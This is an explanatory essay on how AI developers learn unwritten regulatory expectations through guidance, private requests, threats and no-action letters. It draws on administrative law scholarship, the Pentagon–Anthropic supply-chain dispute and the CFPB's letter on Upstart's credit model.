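# Informal regulatory expectations and how AI developers learn what passes

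## What informal regulatory expectations are

An informal regulatory expectation is something an authority wants from a company but has not put in a binding, published rule. Banks and brokers have worked under such expectations for decades, learning them from an examiner's remark, a staff letter to a competitor or a speech about what the agency dislikes. AI developers now learn them in much the same way, often with less written law to rely on.

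Suppose a developer has just finished a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The company's own tests show that the model is better at breaking into computers than anything it has sold before, and it has to decide whether to release it. No published federal rule in the United States sets a limit on this ability, so the company has to guess from hints what officials will accept. It has a government paper on good practice, its lawyers' notes from a meeting with officials, knowledge of what happened to a rival's model, and perhaps a phone call asking it to wait. If it guesses wrong, it either loses months of sales or ends up in a dispute with a government.

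### Four forms

The paper on good practice is guidance, which is an agency's published statement of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Guidance has no legal force of its own. Everyone can read it, including competitors and critics, and a company can quote it back to the agency. The company may lawfully depart from it, but knows how the agency is likely to view that choice in a dispute.

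Unpublished criteria are harder to deal with because the company learns only the result of the authority's test. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides through a classified process which AI models count as "covered frontier models" for a voluntary pre-release review. A developer can ask whether its model counts and get an answer without seeing the test.

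Officials also advise individual companies on their own cases. The advice may be a formal document, such as a no-action letter, in which agency staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against the conduct described, or it may be given in conversation. Emma Redmond, a lawyer at OpenAI, told a 2025 conference in Dublin that understanding the EU's AI law better depended on a working relationship with regulators, through which the company could learn how they interpreted it, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Because such advice applies to one set of facts, another company that hears of it still has to judge whether its own facts are close enough.

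An official's request to a company over the phone becomes a threat once the official adds what will happen otherwise. Officials often warn that new or stricter rules will follow if companies do not change their behaviour. Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues in *Ruling by bullying* that such warnings escape public scrutiny because they tend to come in private.

Anyone can look up the text of a codified rule, but it can be hard for outsiders to establish even that an informal request was made, as a recent case shows. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration then asked the companies to pause that work, but could not establish whether all of them did. Two days later, the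 NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The two accounts may not conflict, since VandeHei attributed the request to the administration and the denial came from one agency.

Signals do not always fit just one of these forms. The law review article *Regulation by Enforcement* places them on a continuum from full rulemaking to prosecution, with interpretive guidance, press releases, no-action letters and speeches in between. A speech by an agency head is public, like guidance, but can also work as a threat to a few companies in the audience that know the speaker means them.

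### The codified rule and its exemption

A codified rule is a published, legally binding requirement that an authority adopts by a set procedure. US federal agencies usually use notice and comment, which section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) sets out. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving the legal authority for the rule and either its draft terms or a description of the issues. The version of the section at OpenJurist also requires a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words, posted online. Anyone interested may then submit data, views or arguments. The agency must consider the relevant material and include a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final text. It must generally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, and people may later petition to have it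 changed or repealed.

So a company sees the draft before it binds anyone, can object on the record, and gets reasons it can challenge in court. This takes time and staff, and Congress did not require it for every agency announcement. Interpretative rules, which state how an agency reads an existing law, and general statements of policy, which state how it will use its discretion, need no notice or comment period. The Act defines "rule" broadly enough to cover nearly any agency statement about what regulated parties must or should do, but Jordan points out in *Rulemaking* that these exceptions remove the vast majority of such statements from the procedure.

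It can be hard to tell guidance that is exempt from public comment requirements from a rule that is merely labeled guidance. Levin, in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption*, thinks this may be the most frequently litigated issue of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, conceded in its Recommendation 76-5 that policy statements and interpretive rules are sometimes barely distinguishable from rules that require comment. It also noted that many agencies invited comments on such statements and interpretive rules anyway. Brito (2014) is more critical, arguing that agencies have increasingly relied on guidance over several decades, often to avoid White House review and other checks. Both descriptions can be true of different agencies, or of the same agency in different years.

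Agencies must still publish guidance of this kind in the Federal Register, so the exemption does not allow criteria that a company cannot read. Secret criteria need another legal basis. Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, which may matter for a threshold that the director of the NSA sets. The order's framework is also voluntary, so formally it imposes no requirement that would need a rule.

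### Binding is one thing, precise is another

Whether a regulatory demand is binding is separate from how precise it is, though people often treat "informal" and "vague" as the same complaint. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a broad principle with the UK legal requirement that financial services firms show that fair treatment of customers is at the heart of their business model. This requirement binds every firm but leaves most of them unsure what it requires day to day. Executive Order 14409 specifies up to 30 days of government access before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners, but it doesn't oblige developers to grant any access.

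The legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. An authority settles the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator supplies the content of a standard afterwards, when judging what somebody did. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, but a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because the driver learns in court what was reasonable. Either can be simple or detailed, a point Kaplow made again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012).

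The timing mostly affects cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argued that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to find out in advance what the right conduct is. Standards tend to cost more to use, because each person who wants to comply has to interpret them and each adjudicator has to work out afresh how they apply. The choice between them therefore depends a good deal on how often the requirement will be applied.

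Suppose, for example, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 each time. After 30 uses, each has cost a total of 130. The standard costs less if there are fewer uses than that, and the rule costs less if there are more. For ten uses, the totals are 50 for the standard and 110 for the rule, and for a hundred they are 410 and 200.

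Frontier AI has few developers. If five companies each release three models a year, they need two years to reach 30 uses, and the rule recovers the expense of writing it only if it is still a good rule by then. If the technology moves so fast that the agency has to rewrite the rule every year, the rule always costs more than the standard, at 115 a year (100 to write and 15 to apply) compared with about 60 a year once somebody has written the standard.

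The agency bears the cost of writing a rule, while companies bear much of the cost of using a standard, so an agency short of staff may prefer a standard even where a rule would cost less overall. A secret threshold combines the drawbacks of both, because officials have done the expensive work of settling the content in advance but companies still cannot look it up. Kaplow's other main argument was that people's conduct is more likely to follow the law's content when they can find it out at low cost before they act. A developer cannot adjust a model in training to meet a threshold it does not know. There may still be good reasons for secrecy despite these costs, such as keeping the test from adversaries.

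### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues applied this older debate to frontier AI. They recommended that lawmakers start by mandating high-level principles, for example that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level. They also wanted regulators and independent third parties to closely monitor how developers comply, and governments to urgently build the staff and expertise to judge that compliance. In their view, the requirements should probably become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators learn.

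The proposed oversight is heavy. Before deploying a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would need powers to investigate and considerable discretion to correct what they find, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Some requirements would be more detailed than others. Officials can already list the categories of information that developers should report about their models. Requirements for preventing misuse should stay abstract because the techniques keep changing. For some years, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests mainly with human feedback, but later research suggested that working on a model's internal representations might do better. A law that prescribed the older method would have hindered developers from adopting the newer one.

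The paper ties this advice to seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices, have incentives that differ from the public interest, and can bear legal uncertainty. Finally, they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be better from the start if some of these assumptions are wrong, particularly if good safety measures exist and officials can put them into words, if people outside the companies can innovate on safety about as well as developers can, or if legal certainty is a key aim of the policy.

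The assumption about uncertainty seems reasonable for the largest companies. At the Dublin conference, Ronan Davy, a lawyer at Anthropic, told practitioners to expect ambiguity in the EU's law, adding "and that's OK". A small developer might be less relaxed about it. The assumptions about regulators are weaker. An official who reads a safety case reads what the company chose to put in it, even if judging a plan is usually easier than writing one. Because of this risk, Schuett and colleagues want information-sharing duties and warn of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They also concede that developers' mixed incentives can support arguments for and against firm rules. Distrust of companies is a reason to give them firm rules, but such rules invite box-ticking and gaming, as when Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions.

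Regulation does not always grow more specific with age. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after those requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this history but point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, at first knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology.

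Schuett and colleagues' framework deliberately leaves aside how binding a requirement is, but the first stage of their plan would produce many informal expectations. Developers can learn very little from the phrase "an acceptable level" of risk until an official accepts one safety case and sends another back. From then on, they will study those decisions more closely than the principle. Wu (2011) defends informality on similar grounds in *Agency Threats*, arguing that an agency can reasonably use threats in place of law when facts are unclear and an industry is changing fast, but that this is much harder to justify in a settled industry. Unlike Wu, Schuett and colleagues want a binding principle underneath from the beginning.

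### What regulators have done since 2024

The European Union has come closer to this plan than the United States. Its AI Act puts broad binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code sets them out in detail. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The code's commitments are also becoming more detailed. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turned one measure, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, into a checklist.

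Developers also learn from how the enforcers behave. On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler examined the requests for signs of what the office expects. The office's weakness is capacity. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, a small team to judge the safety cases of the world's largest AI companies.

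The US federal government has taken up oversight of AI without making it binding. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for firmer limits, all on the same day. They have also been planning their own standards body, modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the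 public positions of five large developers and found a variety of proposals "without clear rules".

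## Why companies comply with requests that have no legal force

A developer may lawfully decline the pre-release review under Executive Order 14409, just as a drug company may depart from a guidance document. Refusing a request can still hurt a company far more than complying, even when no court would enforce it. Most of the evidence on how companies make this choice comes from industries much older than AI.

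### What companies told Parrillo

In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo examined whether US agency guidance binds companies in practice. He interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. They worked in eight areas of regulation, including medicines, the environment, aviation and banking. Nearly half came from industry, about a quarter from the agencies, and most of the rest from campaign groups and unions. He started with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States and asked each person whom else to interview.

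This method is good for finding people who know an agency's unwritten habits, but it cannot show how often companies across the economy follow guidance. The sample also leaned towards government. 58 of the 100 interviewees who worked outside the agencies had once worked inside one, and they may have judged their former colleagues' motives kindly.

Parrillo found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. The pressure is strongest when a company needs an agency's approval before it can sell anything. A former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave him two rules for getting a drug approved: find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". If a company asks to run its studies differently, the FDA may say that it can, but that "it will be a review issue", which means the company will find out whether the FDA accepts the studies only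 after paying for them.

Whether a company complies depends largely on whom a delay would hurt. A former senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared carmakers with paper mills, both of which need approvals under the Clean Air Act. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its exhaust emissions. They could sue over a five-year delay, she said, but not over the one or two years that would let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill must renew its emissions permit every five years, but if it applies on time, the old permit stays valid until the new one arrives. The mill can therefore push the EPA harder than carmakers dare to. Pesticide makers do whatever the EPA asks before it registers a product, but they can turn down later requests because the agency must go through a lengthy proceeding to cancel a registration.

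Companies also comply to stay on good terms with officials who monitor them continuously, as bank examiners do. Where the law is complicated, a company will eventually break some part of it, so it follows guidance to earn officials' trust in its good faith before that happens. Compliance officers also push for this from inside the company, since their training and career prospects arguably depend on good relations with the agency. Parrillo attributes the growth of their profession mainly to federal sentencing guidelines and prosecutors' practices, rather than to the regulators who benefit from it.

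Fear of enforcement is the most obvious pressure, but its strength varies a lot. In Parrillo's account, it depends on how likely the agency is to notice a violation, what the proceedings would cost even if the company won, how likely the company is to lose, and how large the penalty would be. In some fields, a company cannot have an independent official examine an accusation without taking a prohibitive risk, so it does what it can to avoid being accused.

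These pressures were mostly weak or absent in a few areas, such as workplace safety at smaller employers and consumer protection by the Federal Trade Commission, and interviewees said that companies in those areas were less likely to follow guidance. This contrast is probably the study's best evidence that the pressures lead companies to comply, because companies that complied out of habit or respect for government would do so everywhere. It also suggests that AI developers, who need no federal licence to release a model, would feel less pressure than drug companies unless officials have some other power over them.

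### Why officials hold to guidance

Guidance would be less of a burden on companies if officials readily granted exceptions. Parrillo found that their reluctance to do so was not normally due to bad faith. Robert Anthony, whose 1992 article shaped how lawyers and courts discuss the subject, had suspected that agencies often meant to coerce companies while pretending that their guidance was optional. Officials find it easier to refuse everyone, because an exception for one company puts its competitors at a disadvantage, and they protest or ask for the same treatment. Journalists and members of Congress may also suspect favouritism. Considering each request takes staff time, and many agencies require a senior official to approve any exception.

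Companies could appeal to an inflexible official's superiors, but they worry about annoying someone they will have to deal with again, and senior officials have their own reasons to support their subordinates. Some officials refuse exceptions because they think the guidance is right. Parrillo considers this the most troubling reason, since an agency that has made up its mind should adopt a rule through notice and comment.

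His remedy is for agencies to explain each exception in writing, publish the explanation and treat similar later cases the same way. He calls this "principled flexibility" and admits it is expensive. His account of officials' motives applies better to published guidance than to private requests. Competitors cannot complain about an exception to criteria they have never seen, so an official who uses secret criteria is under less pressure to be consistent.

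### A decision rule

A company that cares only about expected cost complies with a request when C is less than p × L, where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the authority retaliates if the company refuses, and L is the cost of that retaliation.

Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a release, and the delay would cost $20 million. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing would lead to retaliation costing $400 million. The expected cost of refusing is $40 million, so it delays. It would do the same if it believed the chance was anything above 5%, even if the officials had never threatened or considered retaliation.

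A developer may still comply with a demand that it expects a judge to reject, because a legal remedy can be slow or partial. Suppose its lawyers think they have a 70% chance of overturning the retaliation in court, but that by then the company would recover only half of what it had lost. The expected loss if retaliation happens falls from $400 million to $260 million. With a 10% chance of retaliation, refusing still carries an expected loss of $26 million, before legal fees. If a win in court restored everything, that figure would be $12 million and the developer would refuse.

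Strictly, p should be the amount by which complying reduces the chance of punishment. If there were still a 6% chance that officials would punish the developer after it complied, complying would reduce the risk by only four percentage points, from 10% to 6%. That reduction is worth $16 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. An authority therefore loses leverage if companies expect it to punish them even when they comply.

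Complying can also bring benefits, which reduce C. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading developers that join the voluntary framework under the executive order on frontier models may help write its rules, gain standing from partnering with the government and keep out smaller competitors. If those benefits outweigh the burdens of joining, a developer will join even if it doesn't fear retaliation. The argument was made soon after the order and is partly a prediction, but it gives a reason to doubt that every company that cooperates does so under duress.

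The rule is hard to apply because no company knows p, the probability that it will be punished for refusing a request. Companies have to guess, largely from what happened to others, so one public punishment can make many of them more compliant.

### Wu's defence and Noah's criticism

Tim Wu defends agency threats in fast-changing industries. He argues that no way of regulating is good or bad in itself, so whether threats are justified depends on the state of the industry. Brito replied that this endorses making policy through completely unenforceable threats.

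Lars Noah had attacked the wider practice earlier, in *Administrative Arm-Twisting* (1997). Parrillo describes the article as covering the many kinds of pressure agencies use to impose demands that go beyond the law. In a later article, Noah argued that the FDA had used its power over approvals to extract concessions from companies, in effect giving itself more authority than Congress had given it.

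Parrillo's interviews support both sides. One former senior FDA official thought companies should be grateful for early signals, and imagined one saying "thank God I found out" before spending $100 million on a study the agency would reject. This supports Wu, since a formal rule might have come too late to save the money. But a company that badly needs an approval will give in to an improper demand about as readily as a proper one, because its decision doesn't depend on whether the official had authority to make the request. This is a serious problem for Wu's argument, because rapid change in an industry explains why an agency might not want to write a rule yet, but doesn't justify letting it obtain things Congress never authorized it to demand.

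Noah's objection is weaker when an agency could lawfully impose the same demand through a slower process. Wu's defence is convincing only if officials treat the demand as provisional and change it as they learn. A request to hold back a model for two weeks while officials examine a new hacking ability might satisfy both Noah and Wu, if some law would allow the officials to order the delay. A permanent demand with a deadline of a few days is much harder to defend on Wu's grounds, however new the technology is.

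### Where US courts draw the line

Courts do strike down guidance that an agency treats as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set aside EPA guidance on monitoring industrial air pollution. It held that the document was in effect a rule, which the agency should have put through notice and comment.

Courts give companies limited protection from the pressure to follow guidance. Parrillo found that judges mainly look at a document's wording, such as whether it says companies "shall" or "may" do something. He could find only one appeals court decision that clearly struck down guidance just because officials applied it rigidly. Agencies have learned to word their guidance accordingly. A former head of civil enforcement at the EPA told him that the agency's lawyers add standard language disclaiming any binding force, and that this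 would usually satisfy a court. The disclaimer doesn't reduce the pressure on a carmaker waiting for its emissions certificate.

A separate line of cases deals with officials who pressure one organization to harm another. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its advocacy for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. It held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech the officials dislike. It also rejected the argument that pressure on business relationships is unrelated to speech.

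*Vullo* protects companies only where speech is involved. If officials asked a developer to postpone a model, the developer would have to show that the officials were reacting to what it had said. In the largest AI case so far, the main constitutional question became whether officials were punishing a company for its public statements or for refusing a demand.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its Claude models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

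On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

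Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and gone beyond the statute. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. The judge found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason. Yet on 4 March,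 the day after the formal designation, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Its ruling differs from the California court's partly because the two courts applied different statutes. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that Anthropic's restrictions could fit this wording whatever the company's motives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's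 conclusions under the narrower definition.

The courts disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. The district court thought the government had failed to show that the refusal alone would have led to the same measures. It noted that the department also claimed to fear secret changes to the models whatever the contract said, and concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the terms on 27 February. If that is right, Anthropic had very little to gain by complying with Hegseth's ultimatum.

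The district court's account is more convincing for the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, which officials announced in posts attacking the company's rhetoric and ideology. A customer that cannot get a term it wants usually buys elsewhere. The company's refusal is at least a plausible explanation for the narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which was the only measure before the D.C. Circuit.

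For other companies, the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law may matter more than its view of the facts. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny reported her warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Its criticism is expected given that support, but the majority's wording does cover much more than sabotage.

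On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

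### Why few companies sue

Anthropic was in an unusual position when it sued on 9 March, because the government had already carried out its threat. The company had less to lose by suing than one that has only received a request. Parrillo notes that only a tiny fraction of guidance ever reaches a court, and that licensing schemes strongly discourage lawsuits. For example, a drug company that sues the FDA over its criteria will still need the FDA's approval for its next product.

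A company that challenges a measure in court may also remain subject to it until the court rules. The California court blocked the measures challenged there within three weeks, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war.

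The harm looked less contained to the company. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it, according to the district court, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for an FDA contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. If L is $2 billion, a developer should accept a delay that costs $20 million to avoid a 1% chance of the same treatment. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

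A company that wins in court may still not get the business back. The California court's preliminary injunction left the department free to buy nothing from Anthropic and to move to other suppliers. Officials can also pressure a company in other ways, such as the export controls Anthropic faced in June 2026.

To get a court's review, a company also needs an agency action it can challenge, and under the Administrative Procedure Act that generally means a final one. Anthropic could point to public posts, a signed letter and a memo, but a developer that agreed to a request over the phone might have no document to show a judge.

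Finally, when a company defeats an unlawful demand, its competitors benefit without having to fight it themselves. They may even do better by staying out. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time the department broke with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but in their personal capacities. Trade associations also filed one, which let their members object without each company putting its own name forward.

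Anthropic continued to deal with the government after suing. In April, with both cases under way, its chief executive held talks with senior White House officials about Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports, the NSA had begun to use it. Officials wanted the model badly enough to keep talking, but a smaller developer with nothing comparable to offer could not count on the same treatment.

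## No-action letters and other individual rulings

A company that wants to avoid a court fight with an agency can ask the agency's staff in advance whether a plan is acceptable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale and trading of shares, has answered such questions for decades through no-action letters. In 2025, a small company, BirchBioMed, wanted to stop filing reports about shares it had sold under Regulation A, a set of lighter rules for small offerings. It failed one technical condition for stopping, but it had offered to undo the sales and none of the shares were still outstanding. SEC staff wrote on 30 June that they would not recommend enforcement if it stopped filing, according to Today's General Counsel's *Staff No-Action Letter Highlights Renewed Focus On SEC Regulation A* (2025). Changing the rule to cover this case would have taken much longer.

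### From request to published letter

The company starts by sending the staff a written request. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of and Compliance With Conditions and Representations Related to Exemptive Orders* (2011), the request describes the planned activity, analyses the facts and the law, and lists any steps the company promises to take, such as extra disclosures. Cooley's *New Online Submission Procedure for No-Action and Interpretive Requests* notes that staff do not answer letters about unnamed companies or hypothetical situations, so a company cannot use the procedure to test an idea anonymously.

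A staff member, usually a lawyer, reviews the request. If staff have questions, the company can add facts, promise more safeguards, narrow its plan or give up. Around 2007, the division that handles company filings aimed to send comments within 30 days and met that target about half the time.

If staff agree to the request, their reply can be very short. The SEC's *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980) explained that the same division would begin answering most requests with an endorsement attached to the incoming letter, instead of a separate letter restating the facts. An outsider has to read the company's account of its plan to find out what staff accepted in such a case.

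For a long time, the SEC generally kept no-action letters private so that people could seek advice without exposing their business. In 1968 it asked the public whether it should publish them, noting that secrecy was an odd policy for an agency whose main philosophy is disclosure. It also thought applicants might be more candid if others could read their requests. It has published the letters since 1970. According to the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a company can request temporary confidential treatment. If staff plan to deny it, the company has 30 days to withdraw its letter, in which case staff do not respond and the letter stays unpublished in the SEC's files.

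### What a letter protects against

A no-action letter protects a company from action by the staff who wrote it and, in practice, by their agency. The SEC's commissioners are not bound by it and could still bring a case, but an internal memo from 1977, which the inspector general quoted, described this as very unlikely.

The letter offers much less protection from anyone else. The SEC said in 1976 that such letters were not meant to affect the rights of private persons, so an investor can still sue over conduct that staff decided to let pass. A court can also reach its own view of the law, since staff expressly decline to give a legal conclusion. The protection disappears if the facts differ from those in the request.

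Companies that need more than a no-action letter can apply for an exemptive order, formal permission to do something that securities law would otherwise prohibit. An order prevents the SEC from suing as long as the company's facts were accurate and it keeps to the conditions. According to the 1977 memo, people understood an order to rule out private lawsuits too, at least in practice. But Congress has limited when the SEC may grant an order, and the agency generally has to find that it serves the public interest.

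Staff often agree to a request because of what the company has promised, but the inspector general found that the SEC was poor at checking those promises. The divisions that wrote the letters left the checking to the agency's examiners, whose tracking system did not record which letter a violation related to. Even so, a sample of examination reports contained numerous cases of companies breaching the conditions of orders or letters. Staff had not considered this a large risk because a company that breaks its conditions automatically loses its protection, but that safeguard works only if someone notices the breach.

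### How letters become precedent

In 2008 the investment firm TCW asked SEC staff whether it could show clients which holdings had most helped and most hurt a portfolio's performance, provided that it listed at least five of each. TCW proposed the minimum of five itself; the statute does not specify it. The no-action letter formally covered only TCW, but once the SEC had published the exchange, any other firm could copy the format, expecting that staff would find it hard to object. There have been thousands of such exchanges, so securities lawyers can often predict what staff will accept without asking them.

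Together, no-action letters work much like a set of rules, but an agency writing rules has to hear from the people they affect. A no-action letter begins with one company's facts, as its lawyers describe them, and the investors on the other side usually learn of it afterwards. The procedure takes little work for the agency and gives it real examples to consider. In Kaplow's terms, it lets the agency fill in a standard case by case before anyone acts, rather than in court afterwards.

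Staff can also withdraw a letter. The SEC's *Modified or Withdrawn Staff Statements* lists a 1976 letter to the firm A.R. Schmeidler that staff withdrew on 4 November 2022. The SEC warns that the list is incomplete and that later regulation may have superseded other letters, so a company must work out for itself whether an old letter is still safe to follow.

Other agencies have adopted versions of the procedure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Informal Staff Advice on Regulatory Requirements; Interpretive Order Regarding No-Action Letter Process* (2005) announced one by clarifying that companies could request no-action letters under an existing regulation on informal advice. The Premerger Notification Office, part of the Federal Trade Commission, advises companies on whether they must report a planned merger to the antitrust authorities before completing it. It publishes many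 of its informal answers with the names removed, which helps keep deals confidential while letting other lawyers learn how the office reads the rules. Those lawyers may find it harder to judge whether their own deal is similar, because the details that identify a deal sometimes also decided the answer.

### Upstart's credit model

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending in the United States, issued its first no-action letter in September 2017 to Upstart, an online platform through which banks make personal loans. Upstart's machine-learning model uses the applicant's education and employment history, as well as the usual credit record, to help decide who gets a loan and at what price.

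The legal risk came from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A model might discriminate without anyone intending it, for example if an applicant's college acts as a proxy for race. When it applied for a second letter, Upstart (2020) argued that the law's general principles were clear, but that it was uncertain how much analysis a lender had to do to show that an AI model complied.

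In the 2017 letter, CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Act. The letter applied to the model as Upstart had described it, and the CFPB stressed that it was not endorsing any particular variable or technique. In return, Upstart agreed to a compliance plan and reported to the CFPB every quarter. It had to compare its model's decisions with those of a hypothetical traditional model that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. If Upstart's model produced larger gaps between groups, the company also had to check whether people with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate in each group.

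The bureau published some results in 2019, in the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional one, and approved loans had average annual percentage rates (APRs) that were 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The fair-lending tests found no disparities that called for further analysis under the plan. Upstart's application for the second letter gave larger gains for the following year, especially for "near-prime" borrowers, whose credit scores of 620 to 660 are slightly too low for the best loans:

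| Upstart's model compared with a traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional approvals, all applicants | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in APR, all applicants | 3.57 points | 4.79 points |
| Additional approvals, near-prime | 95% | 105% |
| Reduction in APR, near-prime | 5.42 points | 6.93 points |

These figures are encouraging, but they come from Upstart, and the bureau did not replicate the analysis behind the ones it published. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison, using its own approximation of the variables that traditional lenders rely on. It tested that model for discrimination, but the test doesn't show that the model was as good as a competent bank's, and a weak comparison model would make Upstart's results look better. The published results also combine the effects of the extra data and the machine learning. A regulator deciding whether to let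 lenders consider education would want to know what that variable contributed by itself.

The bureau issued a second letter in November 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the letter covered the bureau's power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices as well as discrimination. Upstart accepted more testing and reporting, and had to notify the bureau before significantly changing the model.

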